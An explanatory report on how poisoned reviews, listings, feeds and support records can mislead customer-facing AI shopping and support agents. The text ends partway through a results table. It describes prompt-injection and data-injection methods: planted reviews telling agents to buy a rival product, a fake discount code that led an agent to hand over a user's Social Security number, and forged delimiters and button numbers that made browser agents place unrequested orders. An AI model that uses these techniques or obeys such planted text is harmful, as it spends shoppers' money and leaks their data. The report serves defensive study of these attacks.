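# Poisoned business data and customer-facing AI agents

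## What are customer-facing AI agents, and what do they read?

A customer-facing AI agent is a computer system that answers a company's customers in ordinary language or acts for them. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. Ordinary software lets the model search a catalogue, open a web page, look up an order or make a payment. The agent operator is the company that builds or runs the system. It may be a store, a marketplace, or the maker of an app that shoppers use at different stores.

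A customer-facing AI agent has to read business data to be useful: product listings, reviews, ratings, images, prices, stock records, support tickets and customer records. Outsiders write much of this data. Sellers write listings, buyers write reviews, and customers fill in forms whose contents end up in a company's database. Some of these people want to influence what the agent says or buys. Planted content is text, an image or a value that an adversary puts into business data so that an agent will read it. Poisoned data is business data that contains planted content.

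### Three kinds of agent

Stores and marketplaces run their own assistants. Amazon launched Rufus in February 2024 and renamed it Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used it in the twelve months to October 2026. The assistant compares products, answers questions about them and can buy them. For example, a customer can ask it to buy headphones once they are 30% off. According to Amazon, it then keeps checking the price and buys them with the customer's default payment method. A feature called Buy for Me extends this to other merchants' sites, where Amazon supplies the customer's encrypted name, address and payment details at the checkout.

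A support agent helps customers after a sale, so it needs access to the customer database, which holds orders, charges, addresses, delivery notes and past complaints. These records look internal, but customers typed many of the words in them. Many companies run a separate chatbot for support, while Amazon has built it into its shopping assistant, which can track a parcel, guide a customer through replacing a damaged item, help with a cancellation or a return, and pass the customer to a human representative. Since October 2026 it can also update delivery instructions and skip or reschedule recurring deliveries.

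A buying agent works for the shopper. OpenAI's version is the dot, a personal assistant inside ChatGPT that takes on continuing errands. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot spots a price cut on a television its user has just bought and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. OpenAI introduced dots in September 2026 and added a means of payment, ChatGPT Wallet, on 13 November. (OpenAI quickly moved away from an earlier attempt, Instant Checkout, which dates from autumn 2025, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).) Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes how a purchase works. The user registers a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the order's contents, the cost and the card to be charged, and approves with a fingerprint, a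 face scan or something similar. The payment network then issues a substitute card number for the agent to pay with. The wallet was first available to US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan, and OpenAI extended it to US users of the Plus plan on 2 December, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy without approval of each purchase, within limits on spending, category or period, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026).

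Buying agents reach stores through a browser, where they read the same pages and click the same buttons as a person, or through a commerce protocol, a set of agreed message formats that lets the agent's software exchange messages directly with the store's. One such protocol is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a way for an agent to find a merchant's products, fill a cart, pay and follow the order without custom software for each merchant. Google's Universal Cart, which holds products from several retailers inside Google Search and the Gemini app, uses UCP for checkout. It opened in the United States in October 2026, and *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it draws on 60 billion product listings.

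It is hard to tell how much shopping already goes through outside agents. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2026 that few customers do much of it yet. Jassy was not a neutral source, since Amazon had blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its site about a month earlier. Meta says shopping is the top use of Muse. The difference between store agents and outside agents matters for poisoned data because it determines what an operator can do about it. Amazon can delete a fake review from its own site, but OpenAI can't, so an OpenAI agent that reads the review has to work with the page as it is.

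### The agent loop

A shopper might ask an agent to buy a well-reviewed kettle for under $40. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle an agent goes through with any such request, which runs as follows for the kettle.

1. The agent starts with a system prompt, a text in which its developer has laid down how it should behave and which tools it may use. The software adds the shopper's request underneath. This growing text is the agent's context.
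2. The software sends the whole context to the model. The model returns a decision, in this case to call the catalogue search tool with the word "kettle" and a price cap.
3. The software runs the search, and the store's server sends back a batch of product records.
4. The software adds those records to the context, below the shopper's request.
5. The model receives the longer context and decides again. It may open a product page to read reviews, look up a second kettle, put one in the cart or ask the shopper to approve a purchase.

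The cycle repeats until the model treats the task as complete and gives a final answer. The model has no direct access to the store. It bases each decision only on its context, which includes whatever a tool returned in step 3.

No context could hold 60 billion listings, so step 3 depends on retrieval, in which a search system picks the few items that best match the request and sends only those to the model. When the model writes its answer from the retrieved text, engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation. Alexa for Shopping works this way when it answers questions about products and trends with material from *The New York Times*, *Good Housekeeping* and similar publications. In the sample exchange in UCP's *Catalog* specification, an agent requests at most 20 results for running shoes under $150, and 47 items match.

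An attacker's planted content has no effect unless the search returns the listing that contains it, because the model never reads the other listings. Retrieval also splits the judging between the store's server and the model. The server can apply a price cap by comparing two numbers, so a $41 kettle is removed before the results reach the model. But the sample request filters only by category and price. If the kettle request does the same, the model has to decide from ratings and review text what counts as "well-reviewed".

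### Orders and data in one text

By step 5, the context holds the developer's rules, the shopper's request and text written by strangers. The first two are instructions for the agent to follow. The rest is data, which should inform the agent's choice without giving it new tasks. Older software keeps instructions and data separate. For example, a database treats a kettle's description as a string of characters, whatever the text contains, and runs it as a command only if a programmer has made a mistake.

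A language model has no such partition and reads its input as one sequence. Developers mark the parts with labels, braces and quotation marks that show where a tool's reply begins and which words belong to the description field. Models have learned to follow these marks and usually do, but nothing forces them to. Choi and colleagues identify this lack of an enforced boundary as the root cause of the attacks they study, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for agents that browse the web.

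Prompt injection covers attacks that exploit the missing boundary. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who messages a support bot to try to talk it out of its refund rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker stays out of the conversation and leaves text where an agent will read it. The text then reaches the model through a tool while the agent is working on a task for an innocent user. The same instruction is a direct injection if a customer types it into the bot's chat window, and an indirect one if the customer writes it in a complaint form that an employee's agent summarises a week later. In that second case, the victim is the employee's company.

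All of this happens at run time, while the agent is working, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Poisoning the training data is a different attack, in which an adversary gets material into the text a developer uses to build the model. Any effect is stored in the model's internal numbers, can surface in any later conversation, and may take retraining to undo. A poisoned review that an agent reads at run time takes effect as soon as a search retrieves it, and a store can stop it from reaching more agents by deleting it. The same review could in principle affect an agent both ways. Amazon says its assistant uses, among other models, a custom-built one that draws on the catalogue, customer reviews, and community questions and answers, which could describe training as well as retrieval.

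### The kettle record

Suppose the search in step 3 returns an invented product, the Tarn kettle. In the format of UCP's sample record, the agent would receive roughly this:

| Field | Value | What the agent can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| ID | kettle_017 | Naming the product in later tool calls, such as adding it to a cart |
| Title | Tarn electric kettle, 1.7 litres | Telling the shopper what it is |
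| Description | Stainless steel kettle with automatic shut-off | Matching features to the request |
| URL | Address of the product page | Opening the page to read more |
| Categories | Kitchen > Kettles | Checking that it is a kettle |
| Media | A photograph, with a line of text describing it | Judging or describing its looks |
| Price | 3499, USD | Checking the $40 limit |
| Availability | True | Checking that the store can supply it |
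| Seller | Tarn Home, with a link to its refund policy | Knowing whom the shopper is paying |
| Rating | 4.6 out of 5, count 212 | Deciding whether it is well-reviewed |
| Metadata | Collection: Winter 2026 | Anything else the store wishes to add |

The price is in cents, so the Tarn costs $34.99. In OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, the template for merchants who send their catalogues to ChatGPT, the same price would be "34.99 USD". The sample record has no review text, so an agent that needs reviews has to fetch them separately, for instance by opening the product page, which then goes into the context too.

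Some fields have much more room for planted content than others. In OpenAI's schema, availability must be one of five values, and an unrecognised value gets the whole row rejected. The description should be factual plain text, with a suggested maximum of 5,000 characters, which is enough for several hundred words on any subject. A price can't contain a paragraph of text, but it can still be wrong. Sellers, reviewers and the store's own systems fill in different parts of the record, and an adversary can only start from a field they have write access to, meaning one they can put content in.

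There are three ways to poison what the agent reads about the Tarn, and each requires the model to make a different mistake.

In instruction injection, an attacker puts a command in data that the model reads. For example, someone selling a kettle might add a passage to its product description telling AI assistants to buy the kettle whatever the shopper asked for. The attack works if the model mistakes the passage for an instruction and obeys it. Most research on indirect prompt injection has concerned this kind of attack.

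A reviewer can forge a record by writing a review that imitates the layout of the store's data, so that part of it looks like a separate entry with a rating of 4.9. The review contains no instructions, so the model still looks for a well-reviewed kettle under $40, as the shopper asked, but it treats the reviewer's text as a rating that the store calculated. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection (data injection for short).

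**The data may contain a false or persuasive statement.** For example, a seller might falsely claim that a kettle boils in half the time of its rivals, or pay fifty people to leave five-star ratings. The model correctly reads the description as a description and the ratings as ratings, but their content is false, or true but slanted. The same material could fool a human shopper.

A shopper may be unable to tell the three apart. In ChatGPT Wallet, the shopper approves the items, the total and the card, and a Tarn kettle at $34.99 would look plausible. The shopper would notice a $400 kettle or a toaster, but could not tell from this step that the agent chose the Tarn because of a sentence in its description.

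Real planted text sometimes combines types. Khodayari and colleagues found one template 541 times, all on a single host, that tells the model to disregard its previous instructions and also presents the page as the authoritative source on its topic. The first part is an order, while the second is a claim that a model might believe without obeying anything. To find out which part affects the agent, a tester would have to remove each in turn and rerun the agent.

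## Who can write to the data?

Write access to a record like the Tarn kettle's varies by field. Almost any Amazon customer can write a review, but only a seller can propose a new description, and nobody outside the store can change the product's ID.

Amazon publishes detailed rules for what customers post, in its *Community Guidelines*, and for sellers, in its *Product detail page rules* and *Get to Know the Product Detail Page*. Companies seldom publish such rules for supplier files or support records, so those entries describe common practice and will not fit every company.

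| Data | Who can write it | What access costs | Checks | Who can correct or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and star ratings | Customers | On Amazon, $50 of card purchases in the past 12 months | Content rules; software and investigators look for fakes | The reviewer or Amazon; the seller can only report |
| Answers to customer questions | Customers, and sellers who disclose who they are | The same $50 for customers | The same content rules | Amazon; sellers have little power over other people's answers |
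| Titles and descriptions | Sellers of the product, unless Amazon reserves the page for the brand | A seller account | Rules on format and claims; Amazon picks among rival versions | Amazon; sellers can submit corrections |
| Images | The same sellers | A seller account | Image standards; Amazon picks | Amazon; sellers can submit corrections |
| Seller's name | The seller | A seller account | The platform's checks at sign-up | The seller or the platform |
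| Price and stock | Each seller, for its own offer | A seller account | Mostly on format and consistency | The seller |
| Merchant feeds | The merchant, or a firm it hires | The platform's approval | Format checks and a trial submission | The merchant |
| Supplier records | Suppliers and the store's buying staff | A supply contract | Rarely public | The store's staff |
| Web forms that create customer records | Anyone online | Usually nothing | Often little more than a spam test | The company's staff |
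| Support tickets and return notes | Customers and support staff | Usually an account or an order | Rarely public | The company's staff |
| Policy documents | The company's staff; on a marketplace, often each seller | A job there, or a seller account | Internal review, if any | Whoever owns the policy |

### Reviews and questions

The fifty-dollar spending requirement is a low barrier, since the reviewer keeps whatever the money bought. Reviewers don't have to buy the product they review on Amazon, although doing so earns the review a "Verified Purchase" badge. One account can review many products until Amazon notices something wrong. Amazon may then remove the content or close the account, and anyone whose review Amazon has rejected can't review that product again.

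The content rules, written with human readers in mind, prohibit outside links, gibberish, repeated text and pictures made from symbols, which would catch some clumsy planted content. They also prohibit reviews of one's own product or a competitor's. They have no rule about text addressed to an AI assistant, though a moderator who saw such a passage could probably remove it as promotion or spam. A false claim about how fast the kettle boils would be harder to catch because it looks like any other opinion.

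Sellers can't delete reviews of their products. Amazon removes a review only if it breaks the guidelines, if the reviewer withdraws it, if the page wrongly combined several products, or if Amazon detects unusual reviewing behaviour. If a rival plants a review against the Tarn, Tarn Home can report it but must wait for Amazon to act.

Questions and answers probably have fewer human readers than they used to. Amazon has moved them off the main product page and replaced them with a search box, according to Kessler (2026), in *Amazon Buried Your Q&A Section. The AI Assistant Still Reads Every Word*. Alexa for Shopping still draws on them. Kessler's firm sells audits of this material to brands, so it has a reason to stress the material's importance. The move also matters for security, because if fewer shoppers browse the answers, fewer will spot a planted one and report it.

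### Shared product pages

If ten shops sell the same kettle on Amazon, they share one product page, identified by a product number called an ASIN. Any of the ten can submit a title, a description, bullet points or images, and Amazon chooses which version shoppers see. When several authorised users of one brand submit conflicting text, Amazon's software may compare their sales volumes, refund rates and buyer feedback. Amazon does not tell them whose version it chose. A brand owner who finds an odd sentence in its listing may therefore be unable to learn from Amazon which partner put it there.

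Brands have some protection against outsiders. Brand Registry is Amazon's programme for trademark owners, and Amazon's *Guide to Brand Registry roles* explains that a brand's administrator can give trusted partners a Reseller role, which lets them create new listings. On some pages, everyone else can do no more than add an offer. An error message to that effect appears in a forum post by Seller_H9zYMGnbc0ksb, in *Restricted edit permissions*. (The seller was complaining that it was the registered owner and had received the message anyway.)

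Amazon tightened these controls in June 2026. Salsify's *Amazon’s New Brand Elevation Rule* (2026) describes a programme that gives a participating brand's data the highest priority on the product page. Access appears to be limited to companies that pay Amazon for a dedicated account manager. Separately, since 1 June, sellers have needed a brand's authorisation to create new catalogue entries for its products. Salsify sells software for managing product content, and its account relies on reporting by *The Information*. The change could affect many sellers, because independents make about 60% of Amazon's retail sales, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Brand Elevation Program Puts Brands Ahead of Third-Party Sellers*, though some of them sell their own brands.

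All of this limits sabotage by other sellers, but it doesn't stop a company from poisoning its own listing. If Tarn Home owns the Tarn brand, the new rules give it more control over the text. Amazon's *ASIN creation policy* makes it harder for an attacker to fill the catalogue with new listings, because new sellers can create only a limited number each week until they have a sales history.

Amazon also restricts what a listing may contain. Sellers may not include web addresses, contact details, testimonials or computer code, and must describe the product accurately. The trade news site Novadata reports that titles have been limited to 75 characters since 3 August 2026, and that more than 984 million titles have changed since June. A 75-character title holds about a dozen words, which is too few for a long argument but enough for a short instruction to an AI agent.

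A check on form can even favour false content. In the replies to *Another Seller on Your Listing?*, a post by the Amazon employee Michelle_Amazon, a bookseller describes two cases involving a page with a picture of the wrong item. The bookseller was told that Amazon's system picks the image that best fits its image guidelines, so a compliant photograph of the wrong book can be chosen over a less compliant one of the right book. A vintage-goods seller in the thread says that some sellers use the shared title or description to note the condition of their own item. An agent reading such a page might tell a shopper that a new kettle has a scratched lid when the note describes another seller's kettle.

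Amazon rewrites listings too. On 16 February 2026 it launched a tool that lets brand representatives review its changes, and Dougal_Amazon introduced the tool to sellers in *Engage With Amazon*. One seller replied that they had a few thousand changes to review. Most were minor spelling corrections, but "Ultraviolet Light Protection" had become "UV Ray" in some listings, "Anti UV" in others and "UV Protection" in the rest. So even a brand that is the only seller of its product can't assume it wrote every word on the page.

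Getting a mistake fixed may depend on another seller. In *Unable to update the title of my branded ASIN*, a brand owner posting as Seller_vOXqZCRmqeaaR quoted a reply saying that a change might go through only if the "winning contributor" accepted it, and that this contributor did not have to. The brand owner did not know who the contributor was. Such complaints show that brand owners have not always been able to edit their own listings, but they can't show how often corrections fail, because people post on these forums when something has gone wrong.

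### Prices, stock and merchant feeds

A seller on Amazon sets the price, condition and shipping terms of its own offer, and may use software to do so. *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's assistant for sellers now handles pricing and restocking around the clock. A shopper's agent may then buy at the listed price without asking the shopper again. Amazon keeps an automatic purchase request open for six months and gives the customer 24 hours to cancel the resulting order free of charge. A wrong price could therefore be enough to trigger a purchase.

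Merchants outside the marketplaces reach AI agents by sending a feed, a file with one row for each product. OpenAI takes descriptions, images, prices, return terms and reviews this way. Its feed also has fields for a star rating and a review count, according to Lengow, which prepares such feeds for merchants. On Amazon, customers supply a product's ratings and the seller can't edit them, but in a feed the merchant sends the rating of its own product. A 4.6 from a feed looks the same as a 4.6 from Amazon, but it is only as reliable as the merchant unless the platform checks it against an outside source.

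The checks on feeds mostly concern form and consistency. Lengow describes a trial submission before a merchant's feed goes live on ChatGPT, followed by updates as often as every 15 minutes. The trial can't vet a description that the merchant changes six months later. Google compares feeds with the merchant's own site and may disapprove a product if the price, availability or identifier doesn't match, according to the advertising software company Marpipe. That should catch an out-of-date price, but not a false one that appears in both places, since the merchant controls both.

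There is little public evidence on stock and supplier records. Retailers don't usually publish who can change a warehouse count, how they check a supplier's file, or how often either is wrong. OpenAI's feed no longer includes the quantity in stock, only whether the product is available. A supplier with access to a store's ordering system could presumably overstate its stock to win orders, or put text into a comment field that an AI purchasing agent reads. Both possibilities are inferred from how such systems generally work, and there is less public evidence of them than of fake reviews.

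### Support records

Anyone can fill in a contact form on a company's website. The company's software may then create a customer record from the form, with the visitor's words in fields such as name, job title and comments. Security researchers demonstrated an attack on Salesforce's software by this route in 2025. Submitting a ticket or a return note usually requires an account or an order, but an attacker can order the cheapest item in the shop and may get the money back through a refund.

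A planted review is public, so shoppers, rivals and the platform's investigators can notice it, but a return note may have no human reader if an AI agent handles the return. A company also can't easily reject strange complaints automatically, because the form exists to let customers describe things the company did not expect.

Policy documents look like the safest item in the table when a store's own staff write them, as they normally do, but on a marketplace sellers write some of them. The Tarn's record, for example, links to Tarn Home's refund policy. An agent that follows the link to find out whether the shopper can return the kettle reads terms written by the company that would have to pay the refund. The seller is entitled to set those terms but not to give the agent instructions, and an agent that treats anything labelled "policy" as a rule to follow could miss the difference.

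### One record, several writers

Suppose someone buys the Tarn and later asks the store's support bot where the order is. The bot looks up the order and receives a single record from the company's own database. The store's software assigned the order number and status, a seller supplied the product name, and the customer typed the delivery note.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, used a record of this kind to test programs that screen an agent's incoming data for attacks. The test drew on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. The benchmark has no built-in place for an attacker to write, so Liu chose the product name, a field that an outsider would plausibly control because on a marketplace it comes from the seller. Adding attack text to the names produced 584 poisoned replies, each with the attacker's words inside an otherwise genuine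 record.

Developers therefore can't use the system that data comes from to decide whether to trust it. A rule that trusts the order database and distrusts the web would let the seller's text through with the order status. Setting a rule for each field works better, because the agent can then rely on the status and treat the name as untrusted text. Even these rules fail for a description that three sellers and Amazon's own software have edited, unless the platform records who wrote which part.

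### How outside text comes to look internal

Poisoned text is harder to trace to its writer once it has been copied into another record. In Liu's simulated store, as in a real one, an order keeps the product name from the time of purchase. This is good bookkeeping, because customers should be able to see what they agreed to buy. But if someone buys a product while its title is poisoned, the poisoned text stays in the order after the platform cleans up the listing, and a support bot could read it months later.

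Syndication spreads copies of product data between companies. A merchant can send one catalogue to the payments company Stripe, which passes the products on to AI agents. Stripe's *Catalog feed* explains that the agents can then index, search and rank them. A false description in the merchant's catalogue is therefore copied into Stripe's system and the index of every agent that takes it. The merchant can send a correction, but each index stays wrong until it processes the update. If the merchant planted the text itself, an agent operator who spots it can remove it only from its own copy.

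Sometimes data is copied without the original writer's involvement. The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission* recounts reporting by Modern Retail on Buy for Me, an Amazon feature that lists products from other merchants' sites. In late December 2025, Angie Chua, who owns the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, found the brand's whole catalogue on Amazon after receiving unusual orders, many for discontinued or out-of-stock products. Amazon's page for a vinyl sticker showed a photograph of trousers. Merchants had to email Amazon to leave the programme, and empty listings with search keywords remained even after the removal. This was not an attack, but a shopper's agent would have found the wrong photograph on the sticker's page, and Chua could not log in and replace it.

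An AI summary goes further because it changes the words as well as where they appear. When Alexa for Shopping answers a question about a kettle, it may combine the seller's description with reviews and a customer's answer from two years ago. Kessler notes that sellers aren't shown which sources it used. They also have no field to correct if the answer is wrong. In *Rufus Giving False Information / Raising "Features" Not Part of Product Details* (2025), the seller Seller_Ggt6s7zXEwLbA complained that the assistant was raising features that Amazon's listing form did not ask about, such as whether a fridge magnet leaves residue. That is one seller's account, and the cause may have been an ordinary model error. A planted claim that reached a shopper through the assistant would look the same, and it would be presented as Amazon's own answer.

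If a company's AI agent condenses a customer's complaint into a case note, the next agent to open the file sees text that the company's own software wrote. That agent may mistake a false claim from the complaint for a finding.

### Who can fix what

Two threat models, which formally state what an attacker can and can't do, show how little control an attacker needs. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a set of tests for shopping agents built around a working online shop. Its attackers can write reviews, influence the ratings attached to them and supply seller metadata, but they can't access the platform's infrastructure, the agent's system prompt or the shopper's browser. These limits are deliberate, because no real reviewer or seller can rewrite the whole page.

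*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an even more limited attacker, a provider who writes only about its own product and knows nothing about the user. Because the agent has information about the user, the provider's text can simply instruct it to connect the product with whatever the user cares about, and the agent fills in the personal reasons. In the simulations, this made users more likely to choose the product, even though the provider never saw any private information.

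Defenders have more power than these attackers, but it is spread over several parties.

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Remove or rewrite content; close accounts; block an outside agent | Change how another company's agent treats what it reads |
| Seller | Edit its own offer; propose changes to a shared page; report abuse | Delete reviews or correct an assistant's answer |
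| Supplier | Correct the files it sends | Correct copies that stores have already made |
| Agent operator | Limit what the agent reads, buys and sends | Edit another company's data |
| Shopper | Set a budget; refuse a purchase | Clean the data or redesign the agent |

Amazon appears in two of these rows when a customer uses Alexa for Shopping, so it can fix the problem itself and can't blame another company for it. With an outside agent, one company moderates the data and another controls the agent, and the two may not be on good terms. The platform can see who posted the text and the account's other posts, but it may never learn that the text changed an agent's choice. The agent's operator can see that choice in its logs but has no access to the account's history.

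The shopper sees the least, and would have to read the listings and reviews they had asked the agent to read for them to check whether it had good reasons for its choice. An operator that finds a planted review on someone else's store can tell its agent to skip that page, but has to report the review to the store, as any customer would, to get it taken down.

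## How can a planted entry make an agent act against its user?

A shopper has asked for a well-reviewed kettle under $40. A seller of the Fell, an invented $38 kettle, has posted a review of a competing model, the Tarn, from an ordinary customer account. The review begins with two dull sentences about boiling times and ends by telling AI shopping assistants to buy the Fell instead.

The planted passage has no effect until an agent opens the Tarn's page and the reviews enter its context. If the model takes the passage for an instruction, it looks up the Fell and adds that to the cart instead of the Tarn. The rest of the system then works as designed. The software carries out the model's call because it is valid, and the store accepts the order because it comes from a real customer with a working card.

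A reviewer may give an opinion of the Tarn but has no right to tell a stranger's agent what to buy. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang and colleagues call this an authority mismatch.

Researchers have tried versions of this attack in simulated stores. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) used WebShop, which contains about 1.2 million products copied from the web. The experimenters generated reviews for the products, picked one review of the item the agent was supposed to buy, and added the attacker's text to the end. They counted the attack as a success if the agent visited the item's page and then chose something else. StakeBench, the shopping benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes a stricter version, in which the attack succeeds only if the agent buys the product that the planted review recommends. The Fell's seller needs this stricter result,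 because a shopper whose agent only rejects the Tarn could end up with another competitor's kettle.

### Why a business notice can work better than a command

The best-known injections tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. Genuine reviews almost never contain such a sentence, and developers have trained models to resist it. A planted business notice is harder to dismiss, because an agent that ignored every real notice would order things that never arrive. The planted notice might report that the Tarn is out of stock until March and that the Fell is its replacement, or that the courier will hold parcels until buyers confirm their address on a form. It doesn't have to contain a command, since the model can work out the next step.

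In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala describes a test at the security company F-Secure. Kankaala built a shopping agent and a mock marketplace, then asked the agent to find the best deal on a spring coat and buy it. One review mentioned a 30% discount code on another website. That site, which Kankaala had also built, asked for a name, date of birth and Social Security number. In 12 of 100 runs, the agent went there and filled in the form using its stored memory of the user. In the other 88, it ignored the review or made up a code. Standard commands to ignore previous instructions did not seem to work on the same model.

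Kankaala chose a cheap model, Claude Haiku, and deliberately left its system prompt vague, so the 12% is weak evidence about commercial agents. There is also no count of how often the textbook commands failed. But the explanation is plausible, because the shopper wanted the best deal and a discount code would have helped. The review wasn't visibly aimed at machines, and a human shopper could have read it as a friendly tip and clicked the same link.

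Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, analyse prompt injections as false context. Whether an agent should act on a request depends on who sent it, who will receive the result, whose information it involves, what it asks for and on what authority. An attacker can lie about any of these. For example, a fake stock warning in a review misrepresents the sender by appearing to come from the store. An automated attacker that manipulated these features succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Some of the difference probably came from repeated attempts, since an automated attacker can revise messages that fail.

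A second experiment in the same paper measured the effect of claiming authority, which was small. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had authorisation to act, while in the other it made an ordinary request. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the claim and in 49.8% with just a polite request in a normal-looking message.

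Timing may matter as well. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attack agents that operate phone apps. They assume an agent will probably ignore anything out of place, so they design their planted text to fit its surroundings. They also aim for a step where the agent is about to make a consequential decision, because most steps are routine navigation. In the kettle purchase, that step is the checkout. Reviewers can't write on the checkout page, but a seller's product title usually appears there.

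### When the model mistakes a stranger's text for the store's

The Fell's seller could also forge a record. Choi and colleagues define this attack, data injection, with a short notation:

- $I$ is the instruction: the developer's system prompt and the user's request.
- $D_T$ is trusted data, which the agent or its tools generate by their own logic. Examples are a product's ID, the name of an email's sender and the record of which tools the agent has already called.
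- $D_U$ is untrusted data, which outsiders can control, such as the text of a review.
- $D_A$ is the attacker's text. The attacker can only put it inside untrusted data, which Choi and colleagues write as $D_U \parallel D_A$.

The model takes the instruction and the data and returns a decision, $LLM(I, (D_T, D_U))$. A successful instruction injection then looks like this:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \parallel D_A)) \approx LLM(I \parallel D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

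The left side is what really happened: the attacker's text sat inside a review. The right side is an imaginary case in which the same text was part of the instruction. The sign between them means that the model's output is almost the same in both cases. For data injection, only the right side changes:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \parallel D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \parallel D_A, D_U))$$

Here the model treats the attacker's text, such as a forged rating of 4.9, as trusted data. A review that is merely false fits neither equation, because the model correctly treats it as untrusted text but may still accept its claims as true.

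Under the definition, whether data is trusted depends on who controls it, whatever the field's name. A rating that Amazon calculates is therefore trusted, at least as a calculation, while a rating from a merchant's own feed is untrusted.

### Why false punctuation works

Software sends records to a model in formats such as JSON, which puts braces around each record and quotation marks around each field name and piece of text. These marks, called delimiters, show where the review stops and the store's own data starts.

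A reviewer can type quotation marks too, so the software puts a backslash before each one, which is called escaping. A parser, the ordinary program that reads JSON, always treats a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the text. It therefore reads a forged record as part of the review, however convincing the forgery looks.

A language model applies no such rule. It estimates what the text means from patterns it has learned, so it may read a forged record with slightly wrong punctuation as a real one. Choi and colleagues call this probabilistic delimiter injection, and they tested several kinds of false punctuation on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly ones and 38.8% with dollar signs, which no parser would accept as quotation marks.

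The structure of the whole record mattered more than the individual characters. Across six models, forgeries that formed a complete record succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fields that did not fit together. This may be a side effect of models' useful tolerance for errors. They learn from a lot of text with typing errors and inconsistent formats, and users want them to cope with it. A model that had learned to overlook a misplaced quotation mark in an honest record could easily do the same with a forged one.

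The attacker must know the format of the agent's records. If the agent is open source, the attacker can read the code, and if it runs on the attacker's own computer, they can often inspect the program or its traffic. Some formats exist only on the provider's servers. Choi and colleagues recovered several of these by prompting the model to reveal them, but this method is less reliable.

### How a request for a summary ended in a purchase

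The experiment most relevant to shops involved agents that control a web browser. When such an agent opens a page, its software turns the page into a short list of numbered buttons, links and pieces of text. The software also keeps a private table that matches each number to the real item on the page. If the model outputs a command to click number 7, the software finds that item in the table and clicks it.

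Suppose "Buy Now" is number 3 in the agent's list of items on the page. The agents that fell for the attack number items in order, so an attacker can work out this number in advance. The attacker posts a review containing a line that imitates the list's format and describes a "Read More" button, also with number 3. The page has no such button, and the attacker has changed only the text of a review.

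A user then asks the agent to summarise the reviews. The model reads the list, finds what looks like a button for reading the rest of a review, and asks to click number 3. The software looks up that number in its table, which is still correct, and clicks "Buy Now". On a site with one-click ordering, that completes a purchase. The model is working on the summary throughout, so a check on whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal would find nothing odd.

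The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, the open-source agent Nanobrowser and Google's Antigravity, which is mainly a programming tool. Antigravity identifies items by their position on the screen as well as by number, and the researchers could forge both. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, whose item numbers are random. Choi's *Agent Data Injection* reports that the attack needs only an ordinary account on the site and still worked on Claude Opus 4.8.

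Asking the user for approval did not help much. According to the paper, Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on the website but did not show which button it meant. *Agent Data Injection*, by the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, says the user instead approves a plan before the model has read the page, and the plan lists only harmless steps. The two accounts may concern different versions of the product. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a default mode in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. This screening could presumably miss the click, because the model treats it as opening a review.

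FPT IS adds that the model noticed the trick only after it had placed the order. It then identified the disguised button, described the review as an attack and refused to click "OK" on the confirmation message, but clicking "OK" would only have closed the receipt.

The researchers reported the attacks to the companies in January 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out in July. OpenAI was included because the team had also fooled its programming agent, Codex, along with Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. In those attacks, the agent mistook a stranger's comment for one from a software project's maintainer and, once the user approved, ran the command the comment recommended. FPT IS quotes Choi as saying in July that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

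An attacker can use the same method to fake a message's sender. Choi and colleagues sent emails to ChatGPT and Claude with a second, forged email inside the text, and the assistants attributed the forged email to the person named in it. A support agent that reads a shared inbox could make the same mistake and treat a customer's words as a manager's.

### Success rates on six models

Choi and colleagues also tested six models from 2025 outside any agent, with no added defence. They gave each model a batch of records containing a forgery and asked a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment or which number belonged to the "Submit" button. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's value.

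| Model | Success on JSON records | Success on web-page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
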